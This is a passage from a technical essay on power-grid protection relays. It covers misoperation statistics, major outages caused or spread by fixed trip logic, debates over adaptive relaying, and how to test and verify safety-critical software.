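As ReliabilityFirst describes it, the category of incorrect settings covers errors in the settings that engineers issue for any relay, from electromechanical to microprocessor, including errors caused by an inaccurate model of the grid. Errors left by personnel happen during installation or maintenance. A technician might leave a test switch open, wire something wrongly or load the right settings into the wrong relay.

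The western figures show a similar pattern. Incorrect settings caused 17 of the 53 misoperations in the last quarter of 2025, relay failures caused 11, and errors left by personnel caused 10. WECC's *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025) attributes most of the region's 35 reportable events in 2024 to poor coordination between relay settings. In the most serious event, an incorrect setting after maintenance disconnected a wind plant but no customers.

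In ReliabilityFirst's region, relay failures, communication failures and other equipment problems account for 44 percent of misoperations, and human performance accounts for 39 percent. The remaining 17 percent are "unknown" or "other". The "other" cases have an explanation that fits none of the standard categories, so the share without any explanation is below 17 percent, and some of those cases may only be entries that an owner forgot to update. But ReliabilityFirst is right to worry about the rest, because an owner who hasn't found the problem can't correct it. In the third quarter of 2024, two of the West's six misoperations with unknown causes were failures to trip during a fault, and WECC warned that they were more likely to happen again because their causes hadn't been found. In Texas, the share of misoperations with unknown causes rose significantly, to 17 percent in 2025.

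### Two readings of the setting errors

One argument for simple logic is that engineers already make too many errors with the settings they have, and more complex logic would give them more to get wrong. NERC gives this some support by warning that automated tools are bringing more and more rules, algorithms and interdependencies into grid operation, although the same passage ends with a call for "agile, adaptive solutions".

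The figures support this argument only weakly. If complexity were the main cause of misoperations, they should have become more common as protection became more complex, but they have declined since 2020. Better reviews and training could have hidden an effect of complexity, so the decline doesn't disprove the argument. The breakdown by cause gives it little support either. Logic errors, the category most closely tied to complexity, account for only 4 percent. Incorrect settings account for far more, but even a relay with one threshold trips wrongly if an engineer chooses the wrong number. Testing the argument would require separate counts of errors per relay for simple and complex relays.

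The other reading is that people make mistakes in calculating and copying numbers, so software should do more of it. Texas RE found that human errors in its region repeatedly involved inadequate error checking, and software is good at checking for errors. A program could recalculate every setting after a change to the grid and check the coordination between neighbouring relays. It could also compare the settings in each relay with the approved file, which would catch settings loaded into the wrong relay.

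Even perfect settings would only have reduced the continent's misoperations in 2024 from 1,085 to about 800, and the misoperation rate from 5.6 percent to roughly 4.1 percent. Automation would not achieve all of that reduction, because a program that uses a wrong line impedance will calculate wrong settings, just as the new relays in Namibia calculated wrong fault locations. A bug in the program could also cause common-mode failures in relays that are supposed to back each other up.

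This second reading is more convincing, but it supports automation only at the design stage, where an engineer can review the results before they reach a relay. An adaptive relay recalculates its own settings in service, without that review. The number of errors people make at the design stage is no evidence that a program would make fewer in service without review.

SERC is collecting more useful data. Its members have divided human errors into subcategories to find which part of the process goes wrong, and they are comparing how each company produces its settings. Misoperations from human error in the SERC region fell 34 percent in 2024, the largest decrease of any region, but NERC cautions that it is too soon to credit this work.

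### Why the record cannot settle fixed against adaptive logic

ReliabilityFirst breaks down misoperations by voltage, owner type, equipment type and cause, but not by whether the settings were fixed or adaptive. To compare the two, owners would have to record the type of setting for correct operations as well as misoperations. Otherwise, ten misoperations by adaptive relays could be ten out of 50 operations or ten out of 5,000.

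The cause categories may also mix evidence for and against adaptive relaying. If the grid changes and a fixed setting that was once correct causes a false trip, the owner would probably report an incorrect setting, even though adaptive relaying is meant to prevent this kind of error. The owner might well report the same cause if an adaptive relay calculated a bad setting and tripped falsely.

Utilities would also have to compare similar lines. They are likely to try adaptive settings where fixed ones work badly, such as on lines where the power flow varies widely. An adaptive relay could then have a higher misoperation rate than the average fixed relay but a lower rate than the fixed relay it replaced.

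Failures to trip are so rare that comparing adaptive relays with fixed ones would take decades. Suppose adaptive relays accounted for one in every hundred operations on the continent, or about 194 a year, and failed to trip half as often as fixed ones, 0.25 percent of the time instead of 0.5 percent. By a standard calculation, an analyst would need about 5,200 adaptive relay operations, or about 27 years of data, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. An analyst could detect a halving of the overall misoperation rate, from 5.6 to 2.8 percent, in two to three years, but most of the errors in that comparison would be false trips.

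## Learning from outages that fixed logic caused or spread

Misoperation reports cover one protection system at a time, so they are a poor guide to what happens when hundreds of devices with similar settings respond to the same disturbance. Several large disturbances since 2003 grew this way, and they are the strongest argument against simple fixed logic.

### Heavy load that looked like a fault

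On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off 61,800 MW of load and affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began with ordinary faults, when several 345 kV lines in northern Ohio touched untrimmed trees. Relays tripped those lines, and their power moved to the lines that remained. At 16:05:57, the heavily loaded Sammis–Star line tripped even though it had no fault.

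A distance element's third zone tripped the line. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end of the line and waits one or two seconds before tripping, as a backup if the protection closer to a fault fails. Because the element divides voltage by current, a heavy load and a low voltage both reduce the impedance it measures. The line's owner, FirstEnergy, rated it at 1,310 MVA. At that load and normal voltage, the relay would measure 345²/1,310, or about 91 ohms. With one and a half times the current and 85 percent of the voltage, it would measure about 51 ohms, which could be within the reach of a long zone 3.

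The angle between voltage and current also matters. Ordinary load draws mostly active power, which does useful work, while a fault draws mostly reactive power, which only sustains electric and magnetic fields. The reactive flow on Sammis–Star had risen almost tenfold during the day, so the line's load resembled a fault in angle as well as in size.

Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3, or on a zone 2 set to do the same job. Some of the zone 2 relays in Michigan reached past the ends of their lines by more than 200 percent and tripped with no deliberate delay. The joint American and Canadian investigation concluded that all these relays had operated according to their settings, and that they greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it.

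The investigators estimated that without those trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. One Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes that afternoon at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating. Operators could have used the time to disconnect some customers and keep the rest supplied. It is less certain that they would have done so, because FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed and one of its two control desks had learned of this only at 15:45.

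### A frequency that never occurred

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused 15 faults on transmission lines, and the protection cleared all of them normally. One fault, a short circuit between two conductors of a 500 kV line, lasted about 42 ms. Solar plants across the region responded by cutting output by 1,178 MW, although none had lost its connection to the grid.

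NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the lost solar generation to a misread frequency. The plants' inverters, which convert direct current from the panels into alternating current, calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped, but the lowest frequency on the western grid was 59.867 Hz.

A fault can suddenly shift the voltage wave in time, and a device that measures over a short interval will register the shift as a change in frequency. One cycle lasts 16.67 ms at 60 Hz and 17.54 ms at 57 Hz. If a fault delays the wave by 0.88 ms, or 19 degrees of a cycle, a measurement over that one cycle gives 57 Hz. The inverters tracked the wave continuously, so the exact shift that would produce this reading would differ, but they were set to trip after only 10 ms, which is less than one cycle.

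Another 450 MW or so came from momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is below 90 percent or above 110 percent of normal. These inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. Roughly 100 MW more tripped on overcurrent protection for reasons that the manufacturers were still investigating. (The rounded figures add up to slightly more than the total.)

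The 57 Hz setting came from a misunderstanding. A table in the NERC standard PRC-024-2 listed how long generators had to stay connected at abnormal frequencies. For the western grid, the times were 180 seconds at 59.4 Hz, 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz and 0.75 seconds at 57.3 Hz. The table's entry for 57 Hz was "instantaneous trip". Manufacturers took this as a requirement to trip, but NERC's investigators thought the standard should only permit a trip at that frequency if the equipment needed it.

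The rules also conflicted. The electrical code required solar developers to install inverters certified to a standard for small generators on local distribution networks. That standard favoured quick disconnection, so that a generator wouldn't keep a local network live after the network had separated from the main grid. An inverter could therefore meet the certification rules and still be unsuitable for the transmission grid. Once the Californian operators knew what to look for, they found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017.

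### Three voltage dips in a minute

In July 2024, a 230 kV line faulted six times in 82 seconds. The protection cleared the faults correctly, but the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it at data centres. NERC found that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of this load. The data centres' own controls had transferred it to backup power.

A typical data centre has batteries that take over when the voltage drops and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within moments. Other data centres use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff normally have to transfer the load back by hand. Some data centres also count voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the whole site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. In one incident, the first three dips came within 16 seconds. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid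 at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between this counter and the line's automatic reclosing, which kept re-energising the fault. A small change to the counter's setting would have prevented that loss. NERC recorded the fourth dip about 21 seconds after the first and the fifth 76 seconds after it, so a counter set to five dips in a minute would not have operated. Neither would one set to three dips in 15 seconds. But the data centres' designers would have needed to know the utility's reclosing sequence to choose either setting.

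A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that a single fault in Northern Virginia led data centres to transfer 2,970 MW to backup power. The sudden loss of load raised the grid's voltage, which made a second group of data centres transfer 1,099 MW. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, with no significant effect on grid reliability.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, says data centres are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. Savalia argues in Power Magazine that the 2024 loss came from two uncoordinated protection schemes, not from oversensitive equipment. Savalia's explanation fits the 2024 event, where the counter accounts for 84 percent of the loss. PJM's preliminary account of the 2026 event mentions only one fault, and a three-dip counter would not operate after one dip, so Bernabeu's explanation fits that event better.

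### Overvoltage in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off all the load in continental Spain and Portugal, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively according to Digital Substation. The official investigation's *Expert Panel Final Report*, published in March 2026 by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, finds no single root cause, but automatic disconnections of generators were central to the sequence of events.

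At 12:32:57, a generator's transformer tripped in southern Spain, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW tripped 19 seconds later, and 928 MW a second after that. Many of Spain's generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down. Each disconnection removed some of that absorption, so the voltage rose and more generators tripped on overvoltage. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

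The normal upper voltage limit on Spain's 400 kV network was 435 kV. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, which left a margin of 5 kV at best. A generator could therefore trip while the voltage was at its permitted limit.

Automatic load shedding also operated but could not stop the collapse. It was designed for a different emergency, a shortage of generation, in which disconnecting customers helps. Disconnecting them also leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage.

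### Correct execution of a wrong specification

A device can fail by not doing what its settings require, or by correctly following settings based on a wrong specification. Replaying the recorded event into a device of the same model helps to distinguish the two. After Blue Cut, inverter manufacturers did this with recordings of the fault, and one model again measured a frequency far below the real one. Because the logic is deterministic, this showed that a healthy unit of the same model would also have tripped, so replacing a unit would not have fixed the problem.

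The relays of 2003 and the data centres' counters also worked as designed. The Iberian case is less clear. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings either diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. A setting that breaks the requirements is an implementation error, but if a setting meets them and still doesn't suit the grid, the error is in the requirements themselves. ENTSO-E's summary doesn't give the number of each kind.

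The designers had mostly not studied what happens when many devices follow the same rule at once. Suppose that 100 solar plants of 10 MW each have a 1 percent chance of tripping wrongly during a nearby fault. If the plants trip independently, the chance of losing 100 MW or more is about one in 13 million. If they all have the same inverter, the same settings and nearly the same voltage, they may all trip together, which would mean a 1 percent chance of losing the full 1,000 MW. The average loss is 10 MW per fault in both cases, and a test of any one plant would give the same result.

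These outages could have happened even if every relay and inverter had passed its acceptance test. They differ from hidden failures, the undetected defects that earlier disturbances exposed, which require at least one defective device.

The designers' incentives made this worse. Savalia points out that transferring a data centre to batteries costs its owner almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers is very expensive. By the cost-threshold rule, the owner should transfer the load at the slightest sign of trouble. That calculation is correct for one building, but it leaves out the harm to the grid when all the data centres in a region do the same.

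### How the rules changed

After the 2003 blackout, NERC had utilities check how much load their relays could carry without tripping. NERC's *Protection System Review Program* (2006) gives the results for lines at 200 kV and above. Of 10,914 line terminals with a zone 3 relay, 2,182 (20 percent) failed the criteria, so the relay on Sammis–Star was one of many. NERC accepted technical exceptions for 297 of them. Of the other 1,885 terminals, 1,520 needed changed settings, 287 needed new or additional equipment, and 65 needed the zone 3 function switched off. In a second review, which covered other relays that respond to load, 22 percent of terminals failed.

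The criteria became mandatory as standard PRC-023 when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved it in *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010). Under the standard's basic criterion, a line relay must not operate at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating for loads that last about four hours. The engineer checks this at 85 percent of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees. The Sammis–Star example used the same current and voltage, so with a rating of 1,310 MVA, the relay must not trip on a load that it measures as 51 ohms at that angle.

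Even this simple rule depends on someone supplying the right rating. In 2003, the regional grid operators used an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA for the same line, which would put the limit at about 63 ohms. A relay that trips at 60 ohms or less at that angle would comply under the grid operators' rating but not under FirstEnergy's.

The new standard also left unresolved the problem of relays that trip on stable power swings, which are oscillations from which the grid would recover if the relays left its lines connected. Balch & Bingham's *FERC Issues Order No. 733 Approving and Directing Certain Modifications to PRC-023-1* (2010), a law firm's summary, reports that FERC gave NERC 120 days to say how it would deal with the problem.

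The manufacturer of the inverters in the Blue Cut event and the Californian grid operator agreed to delay low-frequency trips by five seconds and high-frequency trips by two seconds. These delays make a false trip much less likely, but they also keep an inverter connected for five seconds during a real drop below 57 Hz. NERC also recommended that inverters that stop supplying current during a voltage dip restore their output within five seconds. It based this limit on simulations in which a single fault pushed the voltage below 90 percent at about 7,200 MW of solar plants.

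Such ride-through rules, which require equipment to stay connected through a disturbance, have been slow to take effect. One manufacturer said that about 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Southern California lost about 900 MW of solar output during another fire in October 2017, which NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) investigates. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists further losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 MW in the spring of 2024, all after faults that the protection had cleared normally. Those totals don't show whether the old settings caused the losses. PJM's 2019 guidelines were voluntary, but according to Savalia, inverter-based plants have since come under mandatory standards.

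Data centres are now going through the same process. Ride-through requirements for large loads took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026. FERC has ordered NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by the end of 2026, but PJM expects the voltage and frequency requirements only in 2027. Under Texas guidance, planners who are unsure of a site's trip settings should assume that it will disconnect if the voltage stays below 75 percent for 20 ms, and that it will not reconnect during the simulation. All six faults in July 2024 would have met the condition for disconnection.

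### Whether an adaptive scheme would have done better

Nearly all these remedies replace one fixed rule with another. The relay's reach becomes shorter or the inverter's delay longer, and the device stays just as simple. This is good evidence that fixed logic can be repaired after an outage, but little evidence that it will work in the next unfamiliar condition. The repairs also take years. PRC-023 became mandatory more than six years after the blackout, and the national ride-through rules for data centres will arrive about three years after the first 1,500 MW loss.

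The 2003 blackout offers the best argument for adaptive relaying, but it also shows that such a scheme needs accurate information about which lines are in service. The first of the 345 kV lines tripped at 15:05, an hour before Sammis–Star, so a program could have recognised the growing load and shortened the reach of zone 3 in time. However, the regional operator's state estimator, the program that calculates the condition of the grid from its measurements, failed to solve properly that day, partly because its data omitted a line outage in Ohio. An adaptive scheme that relied on it might have done nothing or calculated the wrong reach, whereas PRC-023's limit works without any of that information.

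At Blue Cut, the input was wrong, so a program that adjusted the frequency threshold would have received the same false 57 Hz reading and could easily have tripped too. A fixed delay gave the inverters the longer measurement they needed. A more sophisticated detector might have recognised the shift in the wave and avoided the five-second wait, but its designers would first have had to know that such shifts were a problem.

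An adaptive controller in a data centre might have made matters worse. If its designers had built it only to protect the computers, it could have learned to switch to backup power at the first voltage dip, because that would nearly always seem right judged only by conditions inside the building. To avoid the 2024 event, designers needed information from the utility and had to give some weight to the effect on the grid. They could have accounted for both when setting a fixed counter.

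The Iberian blackout gives more support to logic that responds to the state of the grid. Many renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output regardless of voltage. ENTSO-E identifies this as one of the causes and recommends dynamic voltage control. Operators also manually switched the reactors that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was too little time to add the rest. An automatic controller could have acted sooner without learning or rewriting its own settings, since an ordinary voltage controller uses a fixed, readable rule to absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises.

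## Checking trip logic before it goes into service

Engineers can argue for simple trip logic without relying on its failure record, because it is verifiable and predictable. They can check before it goes into service whether it meets its specification in every case, and they can work out what it will do in given circumstances, including those in which it will fail.

Predictable failures are easier to cover. An overcurrent relay set at 600 A misses every fault that draws less than 600 A, so an engineer can identify those faults in a study and set another relay to catch them. If a fuse blows in a distance element's voltage circuit, the element measures zero ohms and may trip on ordinary load. Designers can predict this, so they add a check that blocks the element if the voltage disappears without the current surge a fault would cause. An opaque detector might catch faults at 690 A and 710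 A but miss one at 700 A, and engineers can't set another relay to cover a gap they don't know about.

Predictable logic can miss more faults than a learned detector and still be easier to back up. Suppose a simple relay misses 2 percent of faults, all of them with high resistance, while a learned detector misses 1 percent, scattered among all kinds of faults. If a second relay catches nine out of ten high-resistance faults, the two relays together miss only 0.2 percent of all faults. The learned detector would need a backup that covers every kind of fault to get a similar benefit.

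### Listing every case

A two-out-of-three voter is simple enough to check completely. It is specified to trip when at least two of relays A, B and C vote to trip, and a designer can build it as (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C). Each relay either votes to trip or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to check.

| A votes to trip | B votes to trip | C votes to trip | Correct output |
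|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No trip |
| No | No | Yes | No trip |
| No | Yes | No | No trip |
| No | Yes | Yes | Trip |
| Yes | No | No | No trip |
| Yes | No | Yes | Trip |
| Yes | Yes | No | Trip |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Trip |

If the designer forgot the last term, (B and C), the output would be wrong only in the fourth row. A tester would have to try all eight combinations to be sure of finding the error.

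Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations to test. With 20 inputs there are about a million, and testing them all takes 17 minutes at a thousand tests per second. With 64 inputs, testing them all would take about 585,000 years, even at a million tests per second.

Timers and memory add cases because they make the output depend on earlier inputs. Suppose the voter reads the votes every millisecond and trips only after at least two relays have voted to trip for 20 ms. The timer is a counter that goes up by one or returns to zero, so it has 21 possible values. The tester therefore needs to check 8 × 21 = 168 combinations of votes and counter values, rather than the roughly billion billion sequences of votes possible in 20 ms. The table below shows how further features multiply the cases.

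| Logic | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| Three votes | 8 |
| With a 20 ms timer | 168 |
| With a latch that holds the trip, and a reset button | 672 |
| With votes sent over a channel, so that any vote may be missing | 2,268 |
| With three settings groups | 6,804 |
| With a setting that a program can give any of 1,000 values, instead of the three groups | 2,268,000 |

A computer could run two million cases in under an hour, but somebody has to specify the correct output for each. For example, the designer must decide whether a missing vote counts as a vote to trip, and what should happen if the settings change when the timer has reached 15 ms.

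Checking takes much fewer tests if the parts do not affect one another. A voter with possibly missing votes has 27 cases, and a timer that receives only "enough votes" or "not enough" has 42. Checking them separately takes 69 tests, compared with 567 together. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems partly because this makes them easier to evaluate.

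A measured current can take too many values to test them all. If the rule is a single threshold, a tester can check just below and just above it and rely on the rule for the rest, provided someone has confirmed that nothing else in the program affects the result. Without that confirmation, a program that handles an input of 40 correctly may still fail at 30, unlike a bridge, which can carry 30 tonnes if it can carry 40. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from particular combinations of events, so passing a stress test does not show that a program will handle all the milder cases.

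Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use the guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which acknowledges that testing every combination may be impracticable. For the most critical systems, it calls for tests that cover every branch and path through the code. Testing every path is also demanding, because a program with 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row has only 40 branches but over a million paths.

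### How engineers test a relay

A manufacturer runs type tests on samples of a new relay model. These check its accuracy and speed, and whether it withstands heat, vibration and electrical interference. The results apply only to that model and the software version tested.

Engineers also test relays with simulated faults. A computer model calculates the voltages and currents for a short circuit at some point on a line, and amplifiers feed them to the relay. In some test systems, the relay's trip signal goes back to the model and opens a simulated breaker, so engineers can see how the simulated grid responds. They can repeat the test with different fault locations, fault resistances and starting points in the voltage cycle.

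After the relay is set, a technician injects current into it from a test set. If the setting is 5 A, the technician raises the current slowly until the relay operates, perhaps at 5.02 A. The technician then injects 10 A and compares the operating time with the specified time. Passing a large current through the main conductor also tests the current transformers and their wiring.

Replaying a recorded disturbance, as the inverter manufacturers did after Blue Cut, exposes the relay to distortions that a model may leave out. But the recording stays the same whether or not the relay trips, so it cannot show how the power system would have responded to the trip.

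Commissioning tests the installed equipment together, including the communication channel and the breaker. After energising the line, engineers compare the relay's readings with a known load, which can reveal a reversed connection. ONR wants people who did not specify, design or manufacture a safety system to devise its on-site demonstration. For the most important reactor systems, it gives 12 months as an example of how long the on-site test should run before active commissioning.

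Testing continues after the relay enters service. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) explains in *Development of Low-Maintenance Protection and Control Systems* (2011) that electromechanical and solid-state relays need periodic tests because they can fail or drift out of calibration without outward sign. A large utility may own 10,000 to 50,000 relays, and testing 50,000 relays every six years would mean about 23 tests a day. Microprocessor relays monitor themselves, which could make most periodic tests unnecessary, but EPRI warns that engineers first have to find the gaps in this monitoring. ONR tells its inspectors to reject any claim that a system detects 100 percent of its own faults.

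### Finding and correcting the cause of a failure

A readable rule is also useful after something goes wrong. Suppose a distance element trips a healthy line, and its record shows that it measured 51 ohms when its reach at that angle was 60 ohms. The engineer can see that heavy load caused the trip and that a reach of 45 ohms would have prevented it. The engineer can also see that, with the shorter reach, the relay would no longer respond to faults it measures between 45 and 60 ohms.

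If an engineer replays an event that tripped a learned detector with frozen weights, the detector will trip again. The engineer can vary the inputs and may find which features of the waveform matter. But correcting the detector usually means retraining it with the event included, which can change its decisions on unrelated faults. The engineer can rerun the old tests to look for such changes, but cannot tell from the correction itself which decisions are unaffected.

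When independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, ONR says the plant's owner must correct them and re-examine how the developers produced the software, in case they made similar mistakes elsewhere. The owner must then repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence. The re-examination is easier when investigators can trace a failure to a particular line of code and ask why the reviewers missed it.

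### How many demands without a failure

When nobody can list all the cases, testers can take a random sample of them. If a function fails on any one demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

To claim a failure probability below p, the tester needs a run of successes so long that a function with a failure probability of p or more would be unlikely to achieve it. Let a be the chance of such a run that the tester will accept, so that the confidence is 1 − a. Then

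(1 − p)^n = a

and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For 99 percent confidence, a is 0.01 and ln(a) is −4.605. If p is 0.001, ln(1 − p) is −0.0010005, so n is 4,603. When p is small, n is roughly 4.6/p at 99 percent confidence and 3/p at 95 percent.

| Claimed failure probability | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Demands without failure, 99% confidence | Time for 99%, at one minute per test |
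|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 44 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 32 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 320 days |

The 99 percent confidence means that a function that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1 percent chance of passing all 4,603. The chance that a function that passes is good enough isn't necessarily 99 percent, because it also depends on how likely the function was to be good before the test.

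These tests are feasible for many protection functions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that the computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, underwent 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. If a nuclear protection system fails a test, the developers have to correct the software and restart the tests from zero. The system therefore has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. Even a system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has a 37 percent chance of failing at least one of 4,603 tests.

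The formula is based on the number of demands, so it covers failures to trip but not false trips, which can happen at any time. Showing with 99 percent confidence that a relay trips falsely less than once in 100 years takes about 460 relay-years without a false trip. A thousand relays with the same software and comparable settings could accumulate that experience in under six months.

### When the tests differ from reality

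The calculation is valid only if the tests match the real demands in kind and frequency. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which 3,000 successful tests, spread over five kinds of demand, support a failure probability of at most about 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. Only six tests covered the rarest kind, because the testers expected it to make up 0.2 percent of demands. If its real share is 10.2 percent, the limit rises to about 40 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of that kind would lower it to about 2 in 1,000. For a relay, the rare kind might be high-resistance faults, which could become more common in a dry year.

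Long service records have the same weakness. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) considers a client whose operating system has run for about 100 million hours without failing at a particular safety function. That would be more than enough to meet the client's reliability target, but only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones. In one of the paper's examples, a rare combination of inputs puts the software into a maintenance mode in which it doesn't perform its critical function. If that combination never occurred during the recorded service but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there.

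Dependence on something outside the software can be just as hard to notice. In another case Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

### Claims beyond the reach of testing

Some systems need far lower failure probabilities. Aircraft requirements, for example, typically allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that a system meeting this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing one unit until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 units at the same time would still take an average of 114 years to produce the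 first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another 1,000. The observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of running another billion. Claiming more than that requires strong reasons for confidence from before the test, such as a simple design or small changes to a trusted one.

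Finding and fixing errors during the test doesn't help enough. Programmers tend to start by finding the errors that cause frequent failures, so each later error takes longer to find and fixing it prevents fewer failures. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

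Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. If the system in their example received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 16 days. This exception helps with testing for failures to trip, because a relay seldom faces a fault in its zone. It helps less with false trips, because the relay processes new measurements many times a second and could trip wrongly on any of them.

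Regulators also limit the reliability they allow owners to claim. ONR normally accepts a claim of no better than about three failures in ten demands for a computer-based system, unless its owner can justify a better figure. Even with the best evidence, the limit for a single system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Sizewell B needed 1 in 10 million for its reactor protection as a whole, so its designers combined the computer-based system, at 1 in 1,000, with a secondary system at 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two figures assumes that the systems fail independently, and the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can demonstrate such independence for two complex computer-based systems.

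In their later paper *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, which depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but the result then depends more on whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct.

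### Why a change weakens the evidence

Correcting an error in a program can introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that the only apparent way to be confident this hasn't happened is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the correction. They cited evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

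Not every change requires repeating all the checks. ONR allows operators to change trip settings for operational reasons if the available range is limited to values that the safety case already supports. For modified software, it requires an analysis of how the change affects the safety functions. An engineer who changes one readable threshold may be able to show that nothing else depends on it and repeat only the tests that involve it.

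If a fixed program recalculates an adaptive relay's settings, testers can treat the program and the relay as one system and sample from all the grid conditions it might encounter. Their results remain valid as the settings change, as long as grid conditions stay within the range they sampled. If the logic keeps learning in service, however, each update creates an untested version, and with hourly updates no version runs for more than an hour before it is replaced.

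### Three objections

Checking simple logic does not correct a wrong specification, but readable logic makes one easier to find. A tester could confirm every case of the data centres' three-dip counter, and the grid could still lose 1,260 MW. After the 2003 blackout, however, reviewers did not have to wait for each relay to trip to find the ones that reached too far.

Another objection is that modern relays already contain far more software than anyone can check case by case. Filtering, communications and self-monitoring run beneath the simple rule the engineer sets. Moving everything to hardware might not help, because Littlewood and Strigini point out that equally complex hardware may be just as hard to validate. Engineers accept digital relays because of tests, reviews and experience with many identical units, so they can't consistently reject a learned detector merely because nobody can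 test every case.

The formula for failure-free demands applies to any logic. A frozen neural network that passed 46,050 representative demands would have the same statistical support as a distance element that passed them. In both cases, the testers would know the right answers because they had placed the simulated faults themselves. But the network would be weaker in the other evidence that ONR requires. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on deterministic methods, with statistical tests in support, and it expects independent specialists to analyse the source code of the most critical systems. A neural network's code reveals little about when the network will trip, because that depends on the weights.

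Engineers can use formal proof to check some complicated logic without listing every case. For example, the 20 ms timer's counter starts at zero and rises by at most one every millisecond, so it cannot reach 20 in less than 20 ms, whatever the sequence of votes. Software tools can prove similar properties of much larger programs, and researchers have proved some properties of neural networks. Complexity alone is therefore not a good reason to reject logic if someone can prove the properties that matter.

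Proofs can contain mistakes, though, and they apply to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of none where this was yet possible. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

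## Applying the software rules of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

In a process plant, an independent assessor decides whether the evidence for a safety function is good enough, mainly using two international standards. IEC 61508 is for companies that make safety equipment, such as pressure transmitters and programmable safety controllers. IEC 61511 is for plant owners and their engineering contractors, who buy that equipment and build safety functions from it. According to Lundteigen, a third party such as TÜV Süd or Exida usually certifies a product to IEC 61508. The plant's engineers can then rely on the certificate if they follow the product's safety manual.

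IEC 61508 has seven parts. Part 3 contains the rules for software, and Part 7 describes the techniques that Part 3 lists. A company that claims compliance must follow Parts 1 to 4, while Part 7 is only guidance.

### Random and systematic failures

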